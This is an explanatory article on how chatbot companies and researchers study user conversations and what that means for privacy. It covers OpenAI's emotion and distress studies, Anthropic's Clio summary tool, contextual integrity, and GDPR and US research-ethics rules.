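# Monitoring AI chatbot users for research: independent scrutiny and user privacy

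## When the study of chatbot users becomes surveillance

Research on chatbot users examines how people use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and how that use affects them. It relies mainly on usage data, which consists of the text of conversations and the time, account and settings attached to each. The companies that run the chatbots hold almost all of this data. Outside researchers sometimes obtain part of it from a company or from users who volunteer their own histories, and regulators and courts can order a company to produce records. Much of this work is accountability research, meant to let the public, regulators or courts judge a product's effects or a company's conduct. The people whose data is studied often haven't agreed to it and may not know about it, so the research can itself amount to surveillance.

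### One conversation and its possible readers

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his left hand has been numb for two weeks. He adds that he has not told his wife because their marriage is ending, and he asks whether to see a doctor or a lawyer first. Several parties could later read or label these messages.

The provider's servers process a user's message to answer it, and they usually store it. A classifier (a program, often a language model, that labels messages) may tag it as medical or as a sign of distress. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares what five consumer services reserve the right to do next, based on their policies, help pages and settings screens as of February 2026.

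| Service | Training on conversations | Conversations that humans review or classifiers flag |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On by default; a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can override an opt-out for that conversation | Staff and contractors work under confidentiality agreements; no separate retention period disclosed |
| Gemini (Google) | Generally on while the user keeps chat history on | Google disconnects the chat from the account before review and keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original |
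| Claude (Anthropic) | On by default since September 2025; leaving it on extends retention from 30 days to five years, unless the user deletes the chat | Anthropic separates the chat from the user ID before review; it keeps flagged text for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven |
| Grok (xAI) | On by default, with the same feedback override as ChatGPT | Authorised personnel may review; no separate retention period disclosed |
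| DeepSeek | Policy allows it; default setting unclear | Authorised personnel may have access when necessary; no clear retention period |

Christakis compared the rights the companies claim but did not audit their practices, so the comparison doesn't show how often they use those rights. A Stanford team had already read 28 policy documents and found that six US developers train their models on user chats by default, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025).

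All five services in the newer comparison let humans read some conversations, so a hired reviewer might see the man's message. Separating it from his account removes his name but leaves the details about the hand, the wife and the lawyer. Christakis points out that such details can identify a person in context. Users typically cannot find out whether anyone has selected their chat for review. Google warns people not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Christakis regards this as the most candid notice of the five, but adds that under EU law a company cannot use a warning to shift its duties onto the user.

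Researchers can read a user's chatbot conversations if the company shares them, or if the user donates them to a study or posts them online. EU law also gives some researchers a way to obtain company data. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) shows what researchers may see. It used a language model to sort users' chat histories by topic and by how much the users disclosed. The most revealing conversations included persistent fear of death and mental illness that the users linked to childhood trauma.

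A regulator would more likely want the company's internal documents. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven AI companies to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots. The orders also cover how the companies use or share personal information from conversations, according to *Federal and State Regulators Target AI Chatbots and Intimate Imagery*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A company could answer most of these questions without handing over any user's chats.

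If a court ever saw the message, it would most likely be in the man's own divorce. Christakis (2026), in the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, writes that the law treats a chatbot conversation as an ordinary record, without the protection the same words would have in a consulting room or a lawyer's office, and that an opponent in a divorce can demand it. In the United States, the wife's lawyer would probably have to demand it from the man himself. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law on stored messages, likely bars civil subpoenas to the provider for the content of chats. Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre at Stanford's law school, also reads the law as covering both the user's prompts and the chatbot's replies. Such evidence is still uncommon in the public record. TechSpot reports that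 a Washington Post review found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years.

### Surveillance, measurement and consented research

*Surveillance* (Lyon, 2022) defines the term as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details", for purposes that can include protection as well as influence and management. By this definition, a company that scans messages to help suicidal users is carrying out surveillance. Lyon also distinguishes surveillance from "monitoring", a word used mostly by people who want to know whether the practice works, whereas those who speak of surveillance are asking about power. A workable definition for chatbots is systematic observation of people's behaviour by a party with power over them or over the record, usually without their specific agreement. The words "over the record" are needed to cover academics, who cannot close a user's account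 but can publish a sentence that his wife recognises.

Ordinary product measurement falls outside the definition. A company that counts messages per day or times its servers' replies learns nothing about the user's numb hand and does nothing to the user. Consented research mostly falls outside it too, though even willing participants may reveal more than they mean to. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), 188 people discussed a sensitive topic with an interviewing chatbot, and some could then revise the transcript, either freely or with help from an AI. Participants tended to overshare, and the AI-aided editing reduced the identifying details they left in without lowering the quality of the data.

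Five questions bring out the differences:

1. Who observes?
2. What do they see: full text, a label, a summary of many conversations, or a count?
3. Did the user agree, and to this use in particular?
4. What can happen to the user as a result?
5. Who can check the observer?

The answers can change while the software stays the same. A company might build a distress classifier so that its chatbot shows a helpline number when a user seems distressed. If the company later uses the classifier's labels to study its users, or to choose accounts to refer to the police, the second and fourth answers change, even though users have not agreed to anything new. This is function creep, the use of data or tools for a purpose other than the one that justified them.

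A classifier that labels chats can determine who gets watched, because a label can trigger human review or a longer retention period. Lyon treats this sorting of people into categories as a form of surveillance in itself, even without deliberate attention from an operator. By contrast, the US judge Richard Posner argued in 2005 that machine sifting cannot invade privacy, since a computer is not a sentient being and the sifting keeps most private data from human eyes (quoted in Richards, 2013, *The Dangers of Surveillance*). Much the same reasoning supports automated analysis of chats today. It has some force, because a person who fears gossip has less to fear from a program than from a contractor.

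### Contextual integrity

Secrecy is a poor test for cases like the man's, because he wanted somebody, or something, to have the information. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed testing instead whether the gathering and passing on of information fit the norms of the setting it came from. Her theory has since become perhaps the dominant one among privacy scholars in law and computer science, and even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a paper critical of the theory, describes it that way.

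*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes any flow of information by five parameters: the subject, sender, recipient, type of information, and transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information is shared. All five must be specified before anyone can judge the flow. When a patient describes a symptom to a doctor in confidence, the flow fits the norms of medicine. In an example from *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005), the doctor may tell a colleague about the symptom to help with a diagnosis, but may not share the patient's name. A friend who repeats the details of a troubled marriage breaks a norm, even though the friend learned them honestly.

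In the man's message, he is the sender, the provider is the recipient, and the information is medical and marital. He and his wife are both subjects, though she has agreed to nothing. He probably understands the terms to be that the chatbot uses his words to answer him. A contractor who reads the chat is a new recipient. An academic who studies it is too, and also brings new terms. These changes don't necessarily make the flow of information inappropriate, because Nissenbaum allows new flows that serve the purposes of a context. If the purpose of health care is to relieve and cure, sharing the chat for a study that detects bad chatbot advice about numb hands could serve it. The user's click on "accept" does not establish that the flow is appropriate either. Nissenbaum contrasts the theory with "notice and choice", under which almost any practice is acceptable once the company has announced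 it and the user has not refused.

The theory is harder to apply to chatbots than to doctors because people disagree about what kind of setting a chat is. A chat would call for strict confidence if it is like a consultation and less if it is like a web search, while nobody else should read it if it is like a diary. Inferences add another difficulty. A classifier may produce the label "marital breakdown" even though the man never typed those words, and Nissenbaum asks whether the norms that governed the original data are sufficient for what somebody infers from it.

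### What users find acceptable

Tran, Lu and colleagues tested the theory with 300 US ChatGPT users in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, a paper from the 2025 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, which placed them above emails and below phone calls. Even so, 47% had asked ChatGPT for health advice and 21% had discussed personal relationships with it.

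Each respondent then read 30 vignettes, short descriptions in which some organisation obtained their ChatGPT conversations. Seven features varied at random:

- the recipient
- the recipient's location
- the purpose
- which conversations it received
- whether the user had consented or known
- whether the conversations were anonymised
- whether software had removed personal identifiers

Respondents rated how appropriate and how worrying each use was on 100-point scales. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate each one's effect from the 9,000 pairs of ratings.

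Tran and colleagues found that no recipient or purpose stood out as acceptable, and the average appropriateness rating was 37.6. Compared with a hospital, a university social scientist scored 0.3 points higher, a big technology company 1.3 higher and a government agency 0.2 lower, but the study could not distinguish any of these differences from zero. The differences between purposes were also indistinguishable from zero, with research on the risks of AI to society scoring about one point above personalised advertising. Ratings did depend on how the data was collected and handled. Collecting data without telling the user lowered the rating by 4.2 points compared with asking in advance, leaving identifiers in lowered it by 2.0, and skipping anonymisation lowered it by 1.4. Telling people without asking them scored almost the same as asking. Even with every safeguard in place, the estimated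 rating for a hospital was 41, below the midpoint.

These effects are small compared with the ratings' standard deviation of 31 points. But the estimates for recipients are fairly precise, so the survey would probably have detected a large average preference for academics over companies, at least in this format. The format may partly explain the result. Thirty near-identical paragraphs are easy to skim, and the researchers acknowledge that users may draw distinctions that the vignettes lacked. Elsewhere in the same survey, where the data went seemed to matter a good deal. Respondents were fairly willing to give chatbots access to their chat history in return for more personal answers (63 out of 100), and unwilling to see it used to make their social media posts more popular (27). That pattern fits contextual integrity better than the vignette results do. The vignette result is still uncomfortable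 for researchers, since a worthy purpose did not measurably raise the ratings.

### The arguments for scrutiny and for privacy

Supporters of outside access point out that a company studying its own users picks the sample, the classifier and the questions, and decides whether to publish. If it reports that few conversations show distress, outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier missed half the cases unless they can examine some of the data. Independent scrutiny, in which the company does not control the questions, analysis or publication, is meant to make such checks possible. According to Christakis, the criteria, volumes and error rates of referrals to the police are also almost entirely hidden from the public.

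Surveys are a weak substitute for chat logs. Respondents to the AIES survey reported much less sexual role-play than studies of actual logs have found. Tran and colleagues suspect a gap between what people say and what they do, though the samples also differ. Surveys are also too small to detect rare harms. If one user in a thousand is in crisis, a survey of 300 users has about a three-in-four chance of including none of them. The people worst affected may be the least likely to answer.

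Chat histories can add details that questionnaires miss, but they do not show cause on their own. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, and the association was stronger among people who disclosed more about themselves (an interaction of −0.38 in the model based on self-reported use). The paper acknowledges that unhappy people may seek out chatbots and confide in them more.

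Supporters also argue that providers already monitor their users, so a rule that kept academics out would leave providers as the only observers, with nobody to check them.

One argument for privacy is that chatbots draw personal disclosures from users, few of whom know where the information goes. Almost all participants in an interview study, *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), said that they shared more when a chatbot seemed to understand them. One had talked to a chatbot at length about a father's death. Christakis cites a UK study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. If users don't understand the risks, their agreement to the terms of service is weak evidence of what they would accept.

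Being watched also changes what people say. Richards argues that observation pushes people towards "the mainstream and the boring", and that they need room to think, read and confide without an audience. The EFF (Electronic Frontier Foundation), a US digital-rights group, predicts the same for people who ask a chatbot about abortion pills or how to leave an abusive partner. The evidence for chatbots is mixed so far. Most participants in the empathy study took no steps to protect themselves, but a few kept to typing because they feared getting carried away in a voice conversation. Researchers who tell users they are being observed may change the behaviour they want to study. They can get candid data by observing users covertly, but then they do so without consent.

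Richards adds that surveillance can do harm even when nobody changes their behaviour, because it gives the watcher power, including the power to blackmail, discriminate or persuade. He wrote mainly about governments, but held that public and private surveillance are part of the same problem because records pass between the two sectors. Each research copy of the man's chat is one more file that a hacker could steal or a lawyer could demand. A good purpose does not remove that risk or replace the consent that the man never gave.

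Existing monitoring is a good reason not to ban outside research, but a much weaker reason for any particular study, because a second observer adds exposure even while checking the first. A study is justified if it answers a question about harm that could not be answered with counts, labels or willing participants, and if it collects no more text than the question requires. Such studies may also become harder to do. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which the company cannot read users' conversations with its AI, as Christakis describes. In that mode, no reviewer could read the man's message, the company could not step in if he were in danger, and no researcher could learn from its records that the advice was bad.

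### Basic rules in data protection and research ethics

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most of these records. It applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person. Pseudonymous data, in which a code replaces the name and somebody keeps the key separately, generally still count as personal. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, but data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice added that a pseudonymous record may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. Conversations are hard to fit into these categories because de-identification removes a user's name and account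 number but leaves their story, which may be enough to link the record back to them (re-identification).

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including data about health, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. Companies and researchers need a specific ground, such as explicit consent, to process such data. If a man tells a chatbot about his numb hand and his failing marriage, the numb hand counts as health data. The marriage may be what he most wants to hide, but it isn't in a special category unless the text reveals something about the couple's sex life.

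The regulation gives researchers some latitude. It treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data, if safeguards such as data minimisation and, where possible, pseudonymisation are in place. EU or national law may permit research on special categories of data without consent. Researchers may keep data for longer, and in some cases need not notify each person if that would take disproportionate effort. They still need a legal basis for the work.

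The main US rules on human subjects, known as the Common Rule, cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply similar standards to their other research. The rules usually do not apply to a company that funds research on its own users. Under the Common Rule, a person becomes a human subject when a researcher interacts with them or handles identifiable private information about them. A post on an open forum is usually not private, and a separate exemption covers existing information that is publicly available, even if it identifies people. So if the man pasted his chat into a public Reddit thread, an American academic could often study it without asking him and with little review by an ethics board. The GDPR has no equivalent blanket exemption and would still treat the post as personal data.

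Nissenbaum rejects the reasoning that "public is public". Her example is court records, which anyone could read at the courthouse before officials put them online. The records' words stayed the same, but comparing the five parameters before and after shows whether the flow of information changed. A man who asks a forum of strangers about his hand and his marriage has chosen that audience, and a research dataset adds another that he didn't choose.

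## OpenAI's studies of emotion and distress in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI stores ChatGPT conversations on its own servers, so it doesn't need anyone's permission to obtain them. In 2025 it published three analyses of them. One, conducted with the MIT Media Lab, examined emotional use of ChatGPT. Another sorted messages by topic, and the third estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis.

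### Labelling voice conversations for emotional cues

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built 25 classifiers to detect affective cues, which are signs that emotion plays a real part in a conversation. Each classifier is a written question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support or whether the chatbot has used a pet name like "honey". Five broad classifiers run first, covering loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence on the chatbot. The other twenty cover narrower behaviour, and each runs only if a related broad classifier has returned a yes. This saves computing because many conversations contain little emotion, but if the broad classifiers miss a relevant chat, the narrow ones never run on it.

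OpenAI's staff ran the classifiers on transcripts from Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Starting in late 2024, they identified the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on a given day and added them to a group of "power users". They repeated this on a rolling basis and kept everyone in the group until the study ended. They compared this group with a random sample of voice users. The classifiers produced about 36 million labels for more than 3 million conversations. Nobody reviewed the conversations, and the team stored the labels without the text, but it linked them to internal user identifiers so that it could follow people over time.

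Power users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group, and the pet-name classifier more than twice as often. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, most triggered a typical classifier rarely or never, while a few triggered it in over half of their conversations. Over three months, these rates mostly held steady or fell, though they rose for a small number of users. OpenAI enrolled these people on a day of exceptionally heavy use, so part of any decline may be a return to their normal habits.

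The team tested the classifiers on small sets of internal examples, one for each classifier, and checked them further with a pop-up survey, which 4,076 users answered. The researchers could compare answers with labels for about 400 respondents, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad emotional classifiers more often. So the labels probably reflect real differences between users. But researchers can't use them to explain why anyone's behaviour changed, because OpenAI knew too little about these users to distinguish the chatbot's influence from that of other events, such as a bereavement.

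### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that MIT and OpenAI designed together to isolate the chatbot's influence. An ethics board approved the trial, and the team registered its main questions in advance. Participants gave informed consent for their individual data to be analysed and received $100 for finishing. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 completed the study.

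Each participant used a specially created ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or free choice), which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

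| Outcome and scale | Engaging voice compared with text | More daily time with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | +0.03 (not statistically significant) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.04 | +0.04 |

The numbers are regression coefficients that account for each person's starting level, age and gender. A positive number means a higher score at the end.

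The voice results are stronger evidence of cause, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. But they also adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which complicates the comparison because the engaging voice itself increased that time (6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35 for text). The advantages of voice also faded among people who used the chatbot for longer each day.

The association between daily time spent chatting and worse outcomes is weaker evidence of cause, because participants chose how long to talk. The regression accounts for how lonely a person was at the start, but not for later events, such as a breakup in the second week, that could make someone both lonelier and more talkative. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays or the time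 of year as the explanation.

The two study designs gave different results for voice. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers detected emotional cues between 3 and 10 times as often in voice as in text. When the researchers assigned the mode at random, text conversations contained the most emotional cues. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice. Someone with only the company's logs could easily have concluded that voice caused the difference.

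Phang and colleagues also handled consent differently in the two designs. They hold that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, but they did not extend this to observation. For the 3 million platform conversations, they relied on OpenAI's user data policy, and they report ethics-board approval only for the trial.

### Topic labels and employment data

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied the less intimate question of what people use the product for. The team, from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, drew a random sample of messages that people on consumer plans sent between May 2024 and June 2025. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School puts the sample at about 1.1 million conversations, while OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives 1.5 million.

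Software first removed personal details from the messages. Five classifiers then labelled each message, for example by topic and by whether it concerned paid work. The most detailed classifier had 333 categories of work activity. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Nearly 80% of conversations involved practical guidance, information-seeking or writing, and a small share involved self-expression.

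To compare users by occupation and level of education, the researchers used a data clean room, a restricted environment for analysing linked records. They had no direct access to any individual's demographic data, and *How People Use ChatGPT* contains no results for groups of fewer than 100 users. If the man with the numb hand from the previous section were a surveyor, the researchers could learn how often surveyors as a group use ChatGPT for work, but not what he asked about his marriage.

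The same threshold hides small groups, and in the affective-use study a small group accounted for much of the emotional use. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* lists other gaps in the sample, which excludes business accounts, people who were not logged in, and users under 18. Excluding minors matters for accountability because the FTC's orders to chatbot companies concern children and teenagers.

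OpenAI's *Data download* describes a newer sample of 100,000 conversations a month from July 2024 to December 2025, or 1.8 million in total. The sample excludes deleted chats and users who opted out of model training. These exclusions respect users' choices but make the sample less representative, since people may be more likely to delete embarrassing chats. The published figures cover topics and types of request, not distress.

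### Estimating how many users are in crisis

OpenAI put numbers on distress on 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three estimates for the users active in a given week:

- 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.
- 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

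ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The estimate for suicidal planning, 0.15% of users, is therefore about 1.2 million people a week. The same calculation gives 560,000 people for psychosis or mania. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same people may appear in more than one week.

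The rates also depend heavily on the classifier's mistakes. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The share of users a classifier flags has two parts:

flagged share = (share with real indicators × proportion of them caught) + (share without × false-alarm rate)

When very few users show indicators, false alarms can make up much of the flagged total even if the false-alarm rate is tiny. The table below shows what the true number could be if a classifier flagged exactly 0.15% of 800 million users. The error rates are invented for illustration, because OpenAI did not publish its classifier's error rates with the estimates or say whether it had corrected for them.

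| False alarms per 100,000 users without indicators | True number if the classifier catches 80% | True number if it catches 50% | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 million | 2.4 million | All |
| 50 | 1.0 million | 1.6 million | Two-thirds |
| 100 | 0.5 million | 0.8 million | One-third |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | None |

A classifier with 100 false alarms per 100,000 users is right about 99.9% of the people who show no indicators, but two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Even that error rate is hard to achieve, because a week of use gives the classifier many chances to err. Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 per user. If a classifier judged every message separately, it would have to keep false alarms to about 4 per 100,000 messages to stay within that rate.

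OpenAI's estimate could as easily be too low as too high, as the first row shows. OpenAI warns that the figures may change materially as its methods improve. Even a correct flag is not a diagnosis, and the rates cannot show whether ChatGPT worsened anyone's mental health, because people who are already ill use it too.

### Does it matter that no person read the chats?

OpenAI stresses that researchers did not read users' messages for *How People Use ChatGPT*, and Phang and colleagues say the same of their affective-use study. Richard Posner has argued that a machine cannot invade privacy by sifting through data, which would make this a complete defence. Having software label the messages does reduce one risk. If a study's files contain labels but no text, a thief could not use them to read what users wrote about their marriages.

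But a label is also information about a person. A classifier can label nightly requests for reassurance as dependence when the user may not think of them that way. The affective-use study fits the earlier definition of surveillance, which does not require a human reader, even if the study harmed nobody. A program checked thousands of people's voice conversations for signs of loneliness and dependence, and OpenAI kept the results by user for up to three months.

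*How People Use ChatGPT* is closer to ordinary product measurement, because it mostly sorted a random sample of messages by topic and reported on large groups. The October estimates are harder to classify because they report a share of users, not just of messages. To produce them, OpenAI has to link flags to accounts at least long enough to count each person once, and it did not explain how long the link lasts.

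Users had little chance to object. Privacy policies remain the main way for people to learn how chatbot companies process their conversations, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). Users would be unlikely to infer from a general clause about research that a program would score their self-esteem.

How the company uses a label matters more than who or what assigned it. OpenAI already routes some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer, so an automated judgement can change how ChatGPT treats a user without anyone reading the conversation. This may well help people in danger. Fang and colleagues hope their findings will help platforms recognise potentially vulnerable users, and suggest studying a chatbot that becomes more emotionally distant as someone uses it more. Reusing research labels for this purpose would be function creep.

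A statistician who knows the false-alarm rate can correct a total for false alarms, but a person with a wrong label would then get the wrong treatment. In the table's third row, two out of three people whom the company treated as suicidal would have shown no sign of being suicidal. The harm would be greater still if OpenAI also used these labels to refer users to the police. Phang and colleagues present their labels as descriptive statistics about patterns of use, not as precise descriptions of individual interactions, which is a good reason to keep them out of decisions about individuals.

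Keeping people from reading the conversations also weakened the research. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy method limited what they could learn about the content of conversations. It also meant that nobody compared the 36 million labels with the chats they described.

### Accountability and selective release

OpenAI's figures help hold the company accountable because nobody else could have produced them. Before October 2025, outsiders had no way to count suicidal conversations across ChatGPT's 800 million users. The estimate that more than a million people a week have such conversations was unflattering to OpenAI, and regulators and courts can question the company about it. OpenAI also published the prompts for its emotional classifiers, so other researchers can run the classifiers on conversations they hold.

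Critics object that OpenAI still decides what the public learns. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (August 2026), the journalist Eileen Guo reported that researchers complain AI companies release only the data they want others to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, told her. Shayne Longpre, who recently completed a doctorate at the MIT Media Lab, added that no single company's report gives a full picture. The complaint also applies to Anthropic, which publishes reports from its own conversation-summary tool, and to Google, which released a report covering 15 million conversations in July 2026 (Nordqvist, *What Google's new AI study tells us*, 2026).

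Selective release can be a problem even when a company publishes more than good news, as OpenAI's October figures show. The company chose and defined the three conditions, built the classifiers, and announced the rates together with a claim that its newest model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory responses. It also cautioned that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. If it reported a lower rate of suicidal conversations next year, outsiders would struggle to tell whether fewer people were in danger or the definition had changed.

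Academic partners provided only some independent scrutiny. In the affective-use study, OpenAI's own researchers analyzed the platform data, while the MIT researchers advised on the survey and worked with OpenAI on the trial. Registering the trial's questions in advance made it harder to quietly drop an unwelcome result. The platform analysis had no comparable commitment, so it falls well short of independent scrutiny.

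Other evidence suggests that company logs can be misleading even when nobody is hiding anything. Voss (2026), in *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks*, reports on a working paper by Bick and colleagues that compared workers' survey answers about AI with chat logs from OpenAI and Microsoft. The correlations were as low as 0.10. The logs recorded no use for "direct organisational operations", a category that covers 43% of workers. Voss blames the logs, but workers may also misremember what they do. A chart of how people use AI at work could therefore look quite different depending on which source it used.

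Reuel and Longpre responded by building the AI Observatory, a public platform that combines seven existing datasets of conversations that users agreed to share. The company studies lacked this consent. The platform holds 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 users and 52 models, enough to compare everyday uses of different chatbots. It is far too small to check the October estimates, because if 0.15% of its users had shown signs of suicidal planning, that would be only seven or eight people.

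Checking OpenAI's rate would therefore require access to its records. Overcounting is easier to detect than undercounting. An outside team could read a random sample of 400 flagged conversations and estimate the share of correct flags to within about five percentage points. Detecting undercounting would take far more reading. In the table's second row, if the classifier catches 80% of real cases, it misses only about 25 people in every 100,000 users, so a team could read a week of chats from 10,000 unflagged users and find only two or three missed cases. Checking for overcounting would still intrude on the privacy of the people whose conversations are the most sensitive, because strangers would have to read them.

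## Anthropic's conversation-summary tool and its use by outside researchers

Anthropic has tried to let outsiders study people's conversations with Claude without reading them. It built a tool called Clio, in which Claude processes a large sample of conversations and writes a short description of each group of similar ones. Researchers see these descriptions, known as cluster summaries, instead of the conversations. In August 2026, Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and announced that three outside research groups had used it for their own studies.

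### How the tool works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool's design. Take the man with the numb hand and the failing marriage, and suppose he also typed his wife's name and the name of the small firm where they both work. If his chat fell into a sample, it would go through five steps (the outputs here are invented):

1. Claude answers a set question about the chat, such as what the user is asking for. Its instructions allow two sentences at most and forbid personal details and proper nouns. It might write: "The user asked whether to see a doctor or a lawyer first about a numb hand and a separation."
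2. Another program converts each description into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups descriptions with similar numbers. The man's might join several hundred others about preparing for a divorce.
3. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from the tool's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example.
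4. Claude reads 50 descriptions from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a two-sentence summary and a short name, perhaps "Advise people preparing for separation or divorce".
5. Claude checks the summary for private information, and the tool removes the whole group if it finds any.

Anthropic measures privacy on a five-point scale. A text scores 1 if it could single out an individual, 2 if it could identify a particular organisation or community, and 3 if it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. It scores 4 if identifying anyone would take a lot of extra context, and 5 if it is entirely general. Anthropic treats scores of 3 and above as acceptable. The man's original chat would score 1, and the name of his group would score 5.

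In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw chats scored 1 or 2 for privacy, compared with about 1.5% of the descriptions produced in the first step. Almost all the final summaries scored 5, and none scored below 4. Claude did the scoring, so the result depends on how well it recognises private information. Tamkin and colleagues checked this on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details, and Claude classified 98% correctly. The tool offers no mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Tamkin and colleagues explain that such guarantees are hard to apply to free text.

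The method puts each conversation in only one group, so if the man's chat goes in the divorce group, the results leave out his numb hand. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic.

To test the descriptions, Anthropic's reviewers read 200 real conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged as potentially harmful. They judged 96% of the descriptions accurate. OpenAI's study of emotional use lacked this kind of check, which Anthropic could do only by having people read users' chats. The accuracy figures cover descriptions of what a conversation was about. Anthropic warns that they don't apply to labels for a user's emotional state or Claude's behaviour, both of which the outside researchers later studied.

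### Who can trace a summary back to a user

Anthropic's staff see only the summaries and counts when they use the tool for research. The conversations stay in a restricted environment, where a few authorised employees can open individual records. According to Anthropic's user help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, research runs give employees no access to raw conversations.

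The same page discloses a second version of the tool, for enforcing the company's rules, whose results staff can link to individual accounts. This version keeps small groups and skips the final privacy check because it is meant to find rule-breakers. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, explains that enforcement staff look through the group names for likely violations and can then pick out accounts for review. They found a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules, and Anthropic removed the accounts. The company said at the time that it took no automated action based on the groups alone.

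The possible consequences for a user therefore depend on which version of the tool processes the chat, and users have no way to know which one did. The two uses also overlap, because when a research run turns up rule-breaking, Anthropic's standard practice is to pass the aggregated data to its enforcement team. It calls this an important process for its work with outside researchers. The summaries don't identify accounts, but the team could use them to decide what to search for in a run that does. This may prevent harm, but it also means that an academic's question about how people learn can end up guiding enforcement, which is a mild form of function creep.

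Anthropic has also dropped one of its early limits. In 2024 Tamkin and colleagues cited the tool's lack of geographic analysis as a protection against misuse that might threaten civil liberties. By 2026 the tool was sorting conversations by country. A national total puts few people at risk, but the change shows that a company can relax a safeguard as its research interests grow. Cost is no longer much of a limit either. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

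### Three studies by outside groups

Anthropic announced the pilot on 26 August 2026. It had begun working with the three groups in February and had chosen them because they had expertise it lacked and because it already knew and trusted them. Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

| Group | Question | Source of conversations | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
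| Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, Stanford | What work do people bring to Claude, what role do they keep, and where does the collaboration break down? | Claude.ai | People led the work in 72% of conversations and often brought tasks with serious consequences |
| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | How do people feel while using Claude, and how does that relate to its behaviour? | Claude.ai | Users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed |
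| METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | How much time do coding agents save, and does this change with newer models? | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Newer models appear to save significantly more time than older ones |

The Oxford and METR findings are preliminary, since neither group had finished its write-up when Anthropic announced the pilot.

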